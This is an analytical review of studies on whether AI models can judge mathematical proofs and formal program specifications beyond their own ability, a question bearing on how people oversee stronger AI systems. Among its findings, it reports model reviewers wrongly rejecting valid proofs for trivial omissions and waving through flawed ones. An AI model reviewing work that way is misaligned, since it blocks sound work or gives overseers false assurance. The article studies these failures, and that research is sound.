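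The 888 proofs are therefore unrepresentative of what models write. The obviously sound and obviously broken ones are missing, so the same reviewers would probably have higher acceptance and catch rates on an unfiltered set. The selection also puts Intern-S2-Preview, one of the eleven models tested, at a disadvantage.

### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

The experts marked the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. Because the first mistake in a proof is often trivial, they did not stop there.

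The experts marked one fatal error and one recoverable error in an attempted proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the smallest perimeter. The proof shows that a shortest curve would need to have constant curvature, which makes it a circle, and concludes that the circle is shortest. That conclusion is the fatal error, because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. Without that step, the same kind of argument would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer, because every integer n greater than 1 has a larger square, so only 1 can be the largest. The recoverable error is an earlier step that mixes up two sign conventions for curvature.

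A proof counts as correct only if it has neither kind of error. So if a proof's only defect is a mixed-up sign convention, a reviewer that accepts it has missed a flaw. This standard is stricter than many mathematicians would apply.

The reviewers saw the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, and had to list any errors. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each list with the experts' notes and gave credit on a four-level scale. On the circle proof, the levels would work roughly like this:

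| What the reviewer does | Credit |
|---|---|
| Rejects the proof, naming both the missing existence argument and the sign problem | 1 |
| Rejects it, naming only the missing existence argument | 0.75 |
| Rejects it, naming only the sign problem | 0.5 |
| Accepts it | 0 |

Human experts agreed with gpt-oss-120b's grading 96.7% of the time, although it is one of the weakest reviewers in the study. When grading, it had the experts' notes on what to look for, and comparing two lists of errors is much easier than finding the errors.

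The score of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3 to 55.1 once reasons counted. The lower figure is an average of partial credits, not a share of proofs, so the drop doesn't show that a quarter of the model's correct rejections had the wrong reasons. Dividing 55.1 by 73.3 gives an average credit of 0.75 per correct rejection. The model would earn that if every rejection named the fatal error but missed something smaller, and about the same if half its rejections were perfect and the other half missed the fatal error altogether. The share of its correct rejections that missed the main problem could therefore be anywhere from zero to about a half.

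The scale also gives at least half credit for any rejection of a flawed proof, so a reviewer that rejected every proof for invented reasons would score 50 on the flawed ones. The highest score any model got on those was 55.8.

### The results

The table gives each model's score at writing proofs, then its rates as a reviewer. The last two columns show its score on flawed proofs when its reasons count, and its Balanced F1 for the verdict alone.

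| Model | Undergraduate proofs | Qualifying-exam proofs | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Catch score with reasons | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 53.3 | 46.1 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 |
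| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 70.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 27.0 | 16.7 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 55.0 |

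(The last two models have identical verdict-only figures, which may be a copying error.)

The proof-writing scores are less solid than the reviewing scores because they come from a verifier that Kong and colleagues trained on expert annotations, not from the experts themselves. They also changed a lot when the team revised the benchmark. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting scored 75.8 and 66.1 on an earlier version with 296 problems, but 64.5 and 48.9 on the current version. The 48.9 is based on only 45 qualifying-exam problems, so it has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Despite these uncertainties, the best author in the study could not reliably prove these theorems.

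GPT-5.5 judges about three-quarters of the proofs correctly and proves about half of the qualifying-exam problems. The higher reviewing score does not show that it reviews better than it proves, because guessing would get half the verdicts right but prove none of the problems.

Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b accept nearly every proof they review. Opus proves 40% of the qualifying-exam problems and gpt-oss-120b about 2%, yet their acceptance rates as reviewers are almost the same. In a set with equal numbers of valid and flawed proofs, 61% of the proofs that either model accepts would be valid, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5. Since half the set is valid to begin with, acceptance by Opus or gpt-oss-120b is only weak evidence that a proof is valid.

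In the same pile, however, 91% of Opus's rejections would be right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.5's. Opus's reasons for rejecting proofs also earned the highest average credit of any model, 0.92. So when Opus objects to a proof, the proof is usually flawed, and the objection is usually close to the experts' own. An author who wants few but trustworthy complaints might prefer Opus, even though GPT-5.5 catches far more flawed proofs.

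### Are better authors better reviewers?

The two benchmarks mostly contain different problems, so a model's scores on them are not directly comparable. Kong and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the 31 problems that both benchmarks share. They calculated the correlation between success at writing proofs and each reviewing measure across the eleven models. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

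Proof-writing skill had a correlation of 0.784 with catch rate, so models that can write more of the proofs also tend to catch more flawed ones. This counts against relying on a reviewer that could not have written the proofs itself. The correlation with acceptance rate was −0.492, so models that are better at writing proofs also tend to reject more valid ones. Kong and colleagues suggest that these models penalise minor issues. Because the two tendencies have opposite effects on Balanced F1, its correlation with proof-writing skill was only 0.214, which would make proof-writing skill a weak predictor of overall reviewing skill.

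Eleven models are too few to support that last conclusion. The 95% confidence interval around 0.214 runs from −0.44 to 0.72, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or even negative. The interval around −0.492 also includes zero. Only the correlation with catch rate is clearly positive, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.94. These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent, and two of the eleven are the same model at different settings.

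The results also differ on the full benchmarks, where better authors generally get higher Balanced F1 scores. Calculated from the main table with verdict-only rates, the correlations with authoring performance are 0.64 for catch rate, −0.53 for acceptance rate and 0.59 for Balanced F1. Claude Opus 4.8 is a conspicuous exception, and leaving it out raises the Balanced F1 correlation to 0.89.

But a higher Balanced F1 may not mean that a model is better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. If better authors were just stricter reviewers, their catch rate would also rise while their acceptance rate fell. Most of these models accept too readily, so greater strictness brings their two rates closer together, which tends to raise Balanced F1.

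Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people perceive something from how willing they are to report it, offers a way to tell strictness from discernment. It treats each proof as making an impression of soundness on the reviewer. Impressions of valid and flawed proofs form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer accepts any proof whose impression is above some cutoff. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

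$$d' = z(\text{acceptance rate}) + z(\text{catch rate})$$

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the cutoff makes the reviewer stricter or more lenient but leaves d′ unchanged.

Ten of the eleven models have a d′ between 1.2 and 1.5, and only GPT-5.2 is well below, at 0.8. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting and gpt-oss-120b both score about 1.4, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 1.5. Across the models, d′ has almost no correlation with proof-writing skill (−0.05). Most of the difference between the best and worst reviewers in the table could therefore come from how strict they are.

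This is encouraging in one way, because it suggests that a model that can prove almost none of these theorems may be able to tell flawed proofs from correct ones about as well as a model that can prove half. But this depends on whether lenient reviewers can detect some sign of trouble in the flawed proofs they accept. Perhaps gpt-oss-120b detects only the 39% of flaws that are easy to see. Telling it to be stricter would then mainly produce false alarms. One pair of rates per model is not enough to determine which is true.

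A d′ of 1.4 is not very good either. A reviewer at that level can accept about 76% of valid proofs and catch about 76% of flawed ones. If it were strict enough to catch 98% of flawed proofs, it would accept only about a quarter of valid ones.

### Improving the author without improving the reviewer

Comparing one model at two reasoning settings avoids some of the difficulty of comparing different models. When Kong and colleagues raised GPT-5.5 from its high setting to its highest, its undergraduate proof-writing score rose from 53.3 to 64.5. Its acceptance and catch rates each changed by half a point, so the extra reasoning did not help it judge other proofs.

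Training can also improve a model's problem solving without improving its reviewing. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained one copy to solve competition problems. That copy's success rate on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. As a reviewer, it scored within a point of the original model on the paper's own benchmark and worse on four others.

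They trained another copy to label each step of a written proof as correct or incorrect. To get the labels without human annotators, they had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of Lean, then used Lean to find the first line that failed. After training, the reviewer labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of the proofs on their benchmark, up from 48.2%. On a set of human-graded olympiad-level proofs, its macro recall rose from 53.8 to 66.4.

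The solver's training rewarded correct final answers rather than sound proofs, so it might have learned less about rigour than a model trained to write proofs. A four-billion-parameter model may also behave differently from a much larger one. But together with the two GPT-5.5 settings, the experiment is good evidence that becoming a better solver doesn't automatically make a model a better reviewer.

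### Which proofs GPT-5.5 misjudges

Kong and colleagues also sorted two models' mistakes by type. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and 94 of those rejections were over-strict. The model objected to a skipped routine step, an equivalent convention, or a harmless flaw in presentation. In one such case, a reviewer rejected a valid argument about stability because it used a standard approximation without deriving it.

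Some of this strictness may come from the instructions. The prompt told reviewers to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justified it, and to "judge conservatively" where a step was plausible but under-justified. The scoring then treated a review that listed any substantive problem as a rejection, so a model that thought a proof was essentially right but could use one more line would have counted as rejecting it. The experts also had to make close calls about whether a small omission was a recoverable error, which makes the proof flawed, or no error at all. So these 95 rejections do not show that GPT-5.5 misunderstood the mathematics, and different instructions might have prevented many of them.

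The flawed proofs it accepted are more worrying. The next table compares their errors with those in GPT-5.5's own failed proofs and those that Intern-S2-Preview missed.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5's own failed proofs | Flawed proofs GPT-5.5 accepted | Flawed proofs Intern-S2-Preview accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, such as trying to disprove a true statement | 41 (44%) | 11 (10%) | 34 (14%) |
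| Unsupported assumptions and misapplied theorems | 12 (13%) | 1 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Reasoning, such as logical leaps and miscalculations | 26 (28%) | 74 (66%) | 152 (61%) |
| Structure, such as missing cases and wrong cross-references | 2 (2%) | 25 (22%) | 59 (24%) |
| Other | 13 (14%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Total | 94 | 112 | 251 |

When GPT-5.5 writes a proof, it most often goes wrong by misreading the problem or setting out to prove the wrong thing. Errors of reasoning or structure spoiled only 28 of the 245 proofs it had to write, about 11%. But when it reviewed proofs, errors of reasoning or structure were behind 99 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted. Kong and colleagues see a mismatch, because stronger models write more rigorous arguments but still overlook gaps in the arguments they review.

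The mismatch probably has more to do with the selection of proofs than with any special weakness in GPT-5.5. The errors a reviewer misses depend partly on which errors the proofs contain, and most errors in the benchmark seem to be reasoning and structural ones. Intern-S2-Preview accepted about three-fifths of all the flawed proofs, so the errors it missed are a rough guide to the benchmark's contents, and their mix is almost the same as in GPT-5.5's misses. GPT-5.5 missed about half as many reasoning errors and half as many structural errors as Intern-S2-Preview did.

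The counts still show that a model that can write rigorous steps may not notice when a proof lacks them. The largest group, 51 of the 112, consists of unjustified leaps, where the proof contains a substantial claim supported only by a phrase like "it follows that". A strong author may see how to justify the claim and miss that the proof never did, much like the reviewers in Naik and colleagues' study that silently filled in missing arguments. If so, mathematical skill would make this type of error harder to catch. But the weaker model missed twice as many, which counts against this explanation.

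In eleven of the accepted proofs, the only missed defect was a wrong cross-reference, such as citing step 4 for an equality derived in steps 2 and 3. Most users would not mind a reviewer letting that pass. Treating those proofs as correct would raise GPT-5.5's catch rate by only about two points, so such slips explain little of its leniency.

The experts' labels may also favour the models slightly. The experts saw machine-written reviews of each proof while labelling it. They were told not to trust these reviews, but they probably noticed errors that a model had pointed out more easily than errors that every model had missed.

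### Other proofs and newer models

The leniency Kong and colleagues found might be due to their selecting proofs that had confused a model, but *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) suggests otherwise. It collected 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level without that filter. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven models then graded the same proofs, using marking guides that experts had refined for each problem.

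Several of the model graders were too generous even with a marking guide. Claude Opus 4.5's scores averaged up to 0.18 higher than the experts', and those of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 higher. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Llama passed every proof the experts passed, it also passed at least about 70% of the proofs they failed. Its catch rate was therefore at most about 30%, lower than any model's in Kong and colleagues' table.

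All of these models are now out of date. No AdvancedMathBench results appear to have been published for newer models, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four on other proofs. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 had macro recall between 80.7 and 85.4 on the olympiad set where the researchers' small reviewer scored 66.4, and between 81.0 and 86.0 on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' collection of competition solutions. GPT-5.5's figures on VerifierBench correspond to a macro recall of 76, and Claude Opus 4.8's to 67. The newest of these models still misjudged roughly one proof in seven, averaged over valid and flawed ones. The scores do not show how much reviewers have improved, because the proofs are different.

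On Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' own benchmark of 200 proofs, all four models mislabelled the same 26. The models may share blind spots, which would limit how much a second model's opinion adds. Some of the labels may also be wrong. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5 audit 60 steps sampled from the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 26 of the steps to be sound. The researchers think most of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for technical reasons.

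Language models can now write proofs well beyond the level of qualifying exams. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them at a total cost of $36, and ProofCouncil, a more expensive system built on the same model, solved nine. Every submission from a system built on the open model Kimi K3 contained major errors. The organisers brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days to assess the solutions.

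As models solve more problems, the ones left for reviewers that could not have solved them get harder. AdvancedMathBench provides little evidence of how well reviewers do on those problems, because it compares results across models, not item by item. A reviewer that judged perfectly on 48.9% of the problems, GPT-5.5's success rate on the qualifying exams, and guessed on the rest would have a macro recall of about 74, close to GPT-5.5's actual 76.

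## Solutions to problems the reviewer cannot solve

An item-level test needs problems that the reviewer cannot solve, with both correct and flawed solutions to each. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* provides such a collection, ExpertMath, for research mathematics. It starts from 70 problems by university mathematicians in areas such as representation theory and algebraic geometry. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tried each problem eight times, and 38 remained unsolved.

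For each problem, the researchers gathered nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, and checked the final answers and derivations by hand. Some solutions came from GPT-5 Pro and Gemini Deep Think, which could search the web and run code. That probably explains why there are correct solutions to problems the other models never solved.

### Choosing among nine solutions

The researchers told gpt-oss-120b to work through each problem itself, then rate a proposed solution from 1 to 10 without seeing a reference solution. They averaged 64 ratings of each candidate. The top-rated solution was correct for 67.2% of problems, compared with 44% for a random pick. Given one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, the model rated the correct one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

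The reviewer did much worse with the experts' own solutions, rating them above the average wrong solution on only 49% of problems. The researchers attribute this to style, since experts write tersely and model judges tend to favour long, conventionally formatted answers. A mathematician who submitted a short, correct argument would have had little reason to trust the reviewer's rating.

The researchers then compared the ratings with how often the judge solved each problem itself in 64 attempts. The gap between its average ratings for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply as its solve rate fell. The gap stayed above zero even on problems the judge essentially never solved, so it was not merely guessing on them. However, the gap does not measure how many wrong solutions such a reviewer would let through.

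### Testing a solution by its consequences

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* also proposes a way to score a solution without asking a model whether it is correct. The idea is that a correct solution should teach a method that works on similar problems. The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone writes one or two related problems with known answers, which should be easy for anyone who understands the original.
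2. A model reads the original problem together with one candidate solution.
3. The model tries the related problems, many times over.
4. The candidate's score is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer.

In symbols, the score of a candidate C is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{|N(Q)|\,T}\sum_{Q^* \in N(Q)}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v(Q^*, \tilde{C}_t)$$

Here N(Q) is the set of problems related to the original problem Q, T is the number of attempts at each, and v is 1 if attempt t solves the related problem Q* and 0 otherwise.

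One ExpertMath problem about the large symmetry group D₈ reduces to counting the group's "left cells", the blocks into which its elements fall. There are 11,504 of them. One wrong solution also reduces the problem to left cells, but it equates their number with the number of irreducible representations, the basic ways the group can act on a vector space, and so gives 170. A related problem concerns the same quantity for a different group, E₇. A model that copies the correct solution will count left cells, while one that copies the wrong solution will probably count irreducible representations again.

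With this method, gpt-oss-120b's top choice was correct for 76.3% of problems, up from 67.2%, a difference of only about six problems in this small collection. But all four models tested chose better with the method, by 2 to 14 points, and it still separated correct from wrong solutions on the problems where ordinary judging had weakened most. On an easier set of competition problems, ordinary judging was better (93.5% against 85.6% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b), presumably because a model that can already solve the related problems gains little from a good example.

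The score measures whether a solution is useful, so a solution with the right method and an arithmetic slip in its last line might score as well as a perfect one. The method is also better at ranking solutions to one problem than at deciding whether to accept a given solution. When the researchers predicted correctness from the score alone, they were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 73.5% using gpt-oss-120b's ordinary ratings. The method also requires someone to know the answers to the related problems. ExpertMath's contributors received about $600 for each set of a problem, its variants and their solutions. Models can write the variants instead, but then somebody has to check them.

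### Reviewers that approve or reject everything

From their test of models checking their own solutions, Pandit and colleagues concluded that a reviewer may not need to be as powerful as the author. The baseline for that test is a reviewer that approves every step, which scores exactly the solve rate, the share of steps that are correct. If s is that share, a reviewer's advantage over this baseline is

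$$(1-s) \times \text{catch rate} \;-\; s \times (1 - \text{acceptance rate})$$

The first term is the flawed steps the reviewer catches, and the second is the correct steps it rejects. Of the 1,860 steps in the benchmark, 1,080 are correct, so approving everything scores 58%. The table shows by how much five models beat that score when reviewing steps by all three authors, including their own steps if they were one of the authors.

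| Reviewer | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Steps judged correctly | Gain over approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% | 17 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 61% | 3 points |

GPT-5 and Gemini easily beat the baseline. Llama also beats it despite missing nine out of ten flawed steps, so a verification rate above the solve rate is a very easy standard to meet.

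Catching flawed steps is also easier than it sounds, because a reviewer that spots one early mistake can mark down every step that builds on it. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in each flawed solution, GPT-5 found it 63% of the time, Gemini 53% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 26%.

Claude Sonnet 4's results come close to an item-level test because it wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, so the great majority of the solutions it reviewed were to problems it had failed. It accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions in the benchmark and caught 93 of the 158 flawed ones. Its approval raised the chance that a solution was correct from 21% to 39%, but most of the solutions it approved were still wrong.

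When most of the submitted work is wrong, a reviewer's accuracy should be compared with that of rejecting everything. *UQ* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of a set of extremely hard exam questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy, and treats the difference as evidence that checking is easier than answering. In the paper's main comparison of reviewing methods, the published rates imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so rejecting all of them would have been 87% accurate. The most precise method, which required both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve an answer over several rounds of checks, was 85.4% accurate.

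That method was still more useful than rejecting everything, because 16 of the 40 answers it approved were correct. That 40% is about three times the share of correct answers in the pile. But the method rejected three-quarters of the correct answers.

### Sorting questions by whether the model solved them

Older work suggested that models have trouble judging what they cannot solve. *JudgeBench* (2024) found that models were about as accurate at choosing the better of two answers as at solving the questions themselves, but it compared average accuracy rather than results on individual questions.

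A year later, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, looked at individual questions. They gave twelve open models pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and asked which was better. They were studying the converse failure, and found that models misjudged between 14% and 37% of the pairs on questions they could solve. We can also use their figures to work out how the models did on questions they failed. For example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 46.1% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and misjudged 37.3% of the pairs on those. Its correct judgements there make up 28.9 percentage points of its overall judging accuracy of 56.3%. The other 27.4 points must come from the 53.9% of questions it failed, so it judged about 51% of those pairs correctly, which is no better than chance.

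The same calculation for all twelve models, averaged, gives the following. MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro is a broad academic exam.

| Questions | Pairs judged correctly when the model solved the question | Pairs judged correctly when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 57% |
| GPQA | 63% | 47% |

The models kept most of their ability to judge solutions in mathematics, but almost none on GPQA. The 74% figure is the least certain, because some models failed very few of the mathematics problems. The difference may arise because a written mathematical solution has steps to check, whereas many exam questions depend on recalling a fact.

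When Sun and colleagues told the judges the true answer, Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy across the three sets rose from 66.7% to 94.5%. A judge that has the answer needs to do little more than match it, but the jump suggests that these models erred mainly because they did not know the answer. A reviewer of a new proof has no short answer to match. All twelve models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

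A test with larger models is harder to interpret. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-5 try to solve school and competition problems, then find the first wrong step in someone else's solution to each, or report that there was none. On the competition problems, GPT-5's assessment was right 70.5% of the time when it had solved the problem and 24.6% of the time when it had failed.

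Several features of the test undermine the 46-point gap as evidence that reviewing depends on solving. GPT-5 was recorded as solving only 30.5% of these problems, while the far weaker Qwen2.5-7B solved 66% of the MATH problems that Sun and colleagues used, so the grading probably marked many correct answers as wrong. The scoring also required the exact step number, counting from zero. In one example, GPT-4 described the error correctly but received no credit because it called the step 3 instead of 2. GPT-5 named the right step in just 7.4% of flawed solutions.

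The reviewer scored almost only by accepting correct solutions, and it accepted 87.4% of them. The gap between its scores on problems it solved and problems it failed may therefore reflect how many of the solutions it saw were correct. If 79% of solutions were correct for the problems it solved, but only 21% for those it failed, that difference would produce the whole gap even if it reviewed both groups equally well. Easy problems do tend to have more correct solutions. Measuring how often it accepted correct solutions and rejected incorrect ones on the failed problems would show whether it reviewed them less well.

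### Problems that a model never solved in 1,024 attempts

*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* provides the clearest cases of problems that a model cannot solve. It uses 51 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, that the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. It tests whether a model can improve by learning from its own judgements, which would require the model to recognise good reasoning better than it can write it. The researchers registered the test's four conditions and the rule for judging success before running it. The test failed on every criterion, and they cancelled a planned run on a larger model.

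They then tried to show that the failure was general. They took correct solutions, made copies with errors in the reasoning, and measured the probability a model assigned to the final answer after reading each version. A model that follows the reasoning should assign the answer a lower probability after reading the copy with errors. In 17 measurements, on models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probability hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that such models cannot tell good reasoning from bad.

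A reviewer of the paper then noticed that the corrupted copies still showed the original final answer. Suppose a solution contains the line 12 × 17 = 204 and ends with "the answer is 204". The corrupted copy changes the line to 12 × 17 = 214 but keeps the ending. A model asked for the answer can copy 204 from the last line of either version, so the measurement cannot distinguish between a model that missed the error, one that noticed it and one that never read the line. Other evidence suggests that models do copy in this way. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that seven-billion-parameter models from three families gave the right answer at most 2% of the time when the worked solution they were shown stated a conflicting one.

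This mistake invalidates the follow-up but not the registered test, which still failed. A companion paper, *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, connects that failure to training methods in which the model must produce correct solutions itself, so it is weaker evidence about reviewing someone else's solutions.

The researchers fixed the follow-up with four new measurements. In one, they also changed the final answers in the corrupted copies. In another, they measured how unlikely the model rated each word or symbol as it read. Two of the four detected the corruption for every model and every problem. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict worked less well. The Qwen models and those trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 could distinguish corrupted copies from originals this way, but the untuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 could not. The Llama model could do so after five minutes of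 training on 1,000 example verdicts.

So a model's verdict may leave out information that its internal probabilities contain. That is promising for anyone who trains reviewers, but the errors were planted. A changed number is unexpected simply because it clashes with the text around it, whereas a mistake that a capable author makes in good faith usually fits with everything the author writes next.

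### Frontier reviewers on open problems

Stronger models have reviewed proofs of results that nobody had proved before. *QED* (2026) describes a system in which one part writes proofs for open research problems and another checks them. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, the system reviewed 214 candidate proofs across 18 research projects and accepted 17. Experts in the relevant fields then accepted all 17.

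This is the most encouraging result of its kind. The system could not reliably produce these proofs, since only about one candidate in 12 was accepted, yet every accepted proof held up. With only 17 acceptances, however, the true share of sound acceptances could be as low as 84%. If nearly all the 197 rejected proofs were flawed, GPT-5.5 caught almost every flawed proof, compared with 73% on the university proofs of Kong and colleagues. But Kong and colleagues had removed the obviously broken proofs, which a working system produces often. The number of correct proofs among the 197 is unknown, so the share of correct proofs that the checker accepts is also unknown.

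In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used old, weak models as reviewers to imitate a future in which the problems are beyond the best models. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare and valuable, so they allowed a reviewer to reject at most 5% of them and measured how many wrong solutions it could then catch. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b caught 36% of the wrong solutions when it voted repeatedly on whole solutions, so an expert who relied on it would still have had to read the other 64%.

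The same model was much better at judging a single alleged error. Nie and colleagues measured how well its scores separated real cases from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific errors. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the error, as Leike's example of the bug report suggests. Searching for possible errors and then judging each one separately raised the catch rate from 36% to 58%. Nie and colleagues also used this method on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found that every preprint contained mistakes OpenAI's internal models had overlooked.

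### How a reviewer can judge without solving

The simplest way to review a solution to a problem you cannot solve is to check each step. Zhang and colleagues give an example that GPT-4 failed to solve, which is to find 1/a + 1/b if a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42. The solution it reviewed uses the identity a³ + b³ = (a + b)³ − 3ab(a + b), which turns the second equation into 343 − 21ab = 42. So ab = 43/3, and the answer is 7 divided by 43/3, or 21/43. The hard part is thinking of the identity, which a reviewer does not have to do. GPT-4 correctly accepted this solution, but a model that accepts most solutions would have accepted it too.

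A reviewer can also test a general claim on a small case. The wrong solution to the D₈ problem relies on the assumption that a group has as many left cells as irreducible representations. The symmetry group of an equilateral triangle has only six elements, and a reviewer can work out that it has four left cells but three irreducible representations. The assumption is therefore false in general, and the reviewer can reject the argument without being able to find the correct count of 11,504 for the original group. Another flawed solution in ExpertMath relies on the claim that one can build every tree (a connected network without loops) by adding the last point in one of two ways, both of which leave that point with at most two links. Neither way can produce a four-point star with the last point in the middle, because that point has three links.

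A reviewer can also check an argument against known results, since an argument that contradicts an established theorem must contain an error. Sometimes the literature already contains the answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which a model and then human experts screened proposed answers to 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open. They classed 13 of the problems as resolved, and eight of those already had a published solution. A reviewer that can search the literature may find such a solution, but not when the theorem is new.

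All three checks work best on claims that the author has written down and are much weaker at catching what the author left out. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* examines 112 wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b had rated above average but that scored poorly on related problems. Of these, 80 skipped steps that the argument needed, 35 relied on a named result without stating it precisely or showing that it applied, and 77 contained incorrect reasoning, often alongside the gaps.

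Missing cases are especially hard to notice. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 that splits a problem about real numbers into cases but treats only one of them. The open model Seed-OSS-36B approved the step. The argument for that one case could be entirely correct, and checking it would not reveal the omission. To notice it, the reviewer has to work out the full list of cases itself, which is part of solving the problem.

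*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds the same difficulty in a simpler setting. Models were good at judging whether an item belonged to a set and could state the set's rule almost perfectly, but they could not reliably list its members. Their most common mistake was leaving out valid ones. A reviewer can challenge a wrong item but has to redo the listing to find a missing one.

Requiring a reviewer to account for every condition might expose more gaps, but the reviewer then has to understand the problem well enough to do it. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) required a checker to quote the values it relied on and confirm that each condition held. As the problems got harder, the checker met this standard less often and increasingly returned no verdict.

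## Program specifications: does the formal text say what was asked for?

A missing condition does more harm in a specification than in a proof, because a program that violates the condition still passes verification. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the possible mistakes with the small task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 if the number is absent. Each of their four specifications is wrong in a different way.

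| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It allows only lists without repeats | It guarantees nothing about [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], so a program that fails on that list can pass |
| It allows unsorted lists | A correct program that relies on the sorting fails verification |
| It does not allow the answer −1 | A correct program fails verification because it returns −1 when the number is missing |
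| It accepts any position of the number | A program that returns the last 20 can pass |

Ruling out repeats and accepting any position are the more dangerous mistakes because they can let a faulty program pass verification, and nobody has a reason to investigate a program that passes. If a mistake makes a correct program fail instead, somebody will look for the cause.

### How well models write specifications

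Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The models wrote them for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and could run Verus on their drafts. The researchers then executed each specification on the official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed all of these on 77.8% of tasks, compared with 51.1% to 57.8% for other leading models and 21.5% to 25.5% for open models. Models often failed to write a correct specification for problems that they could solve in code.

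Success rates are much lower in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once, such as Amazon's databases. Its model checker explores every state a finite version of the system can reach and looks for violations of stated properties. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.6% of outputs from 25 open models, many of them small, passed this check under one style of prompt. No outputs passed under three other styles, almost entirely because of faults in the test setup, such as files the checker could not find. In a separate test, GPT-5 passed on 7 of 26 tasks (27%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 3 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 1.

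*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from much the same team, gives similar results for newer models. The strongest model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but wrote a specification that passed the model checker 16% of the time. When the researchers told it which names the checker would look for, its pass rate rose to 26%. Open models passed at most 1% of the time under the default rules.

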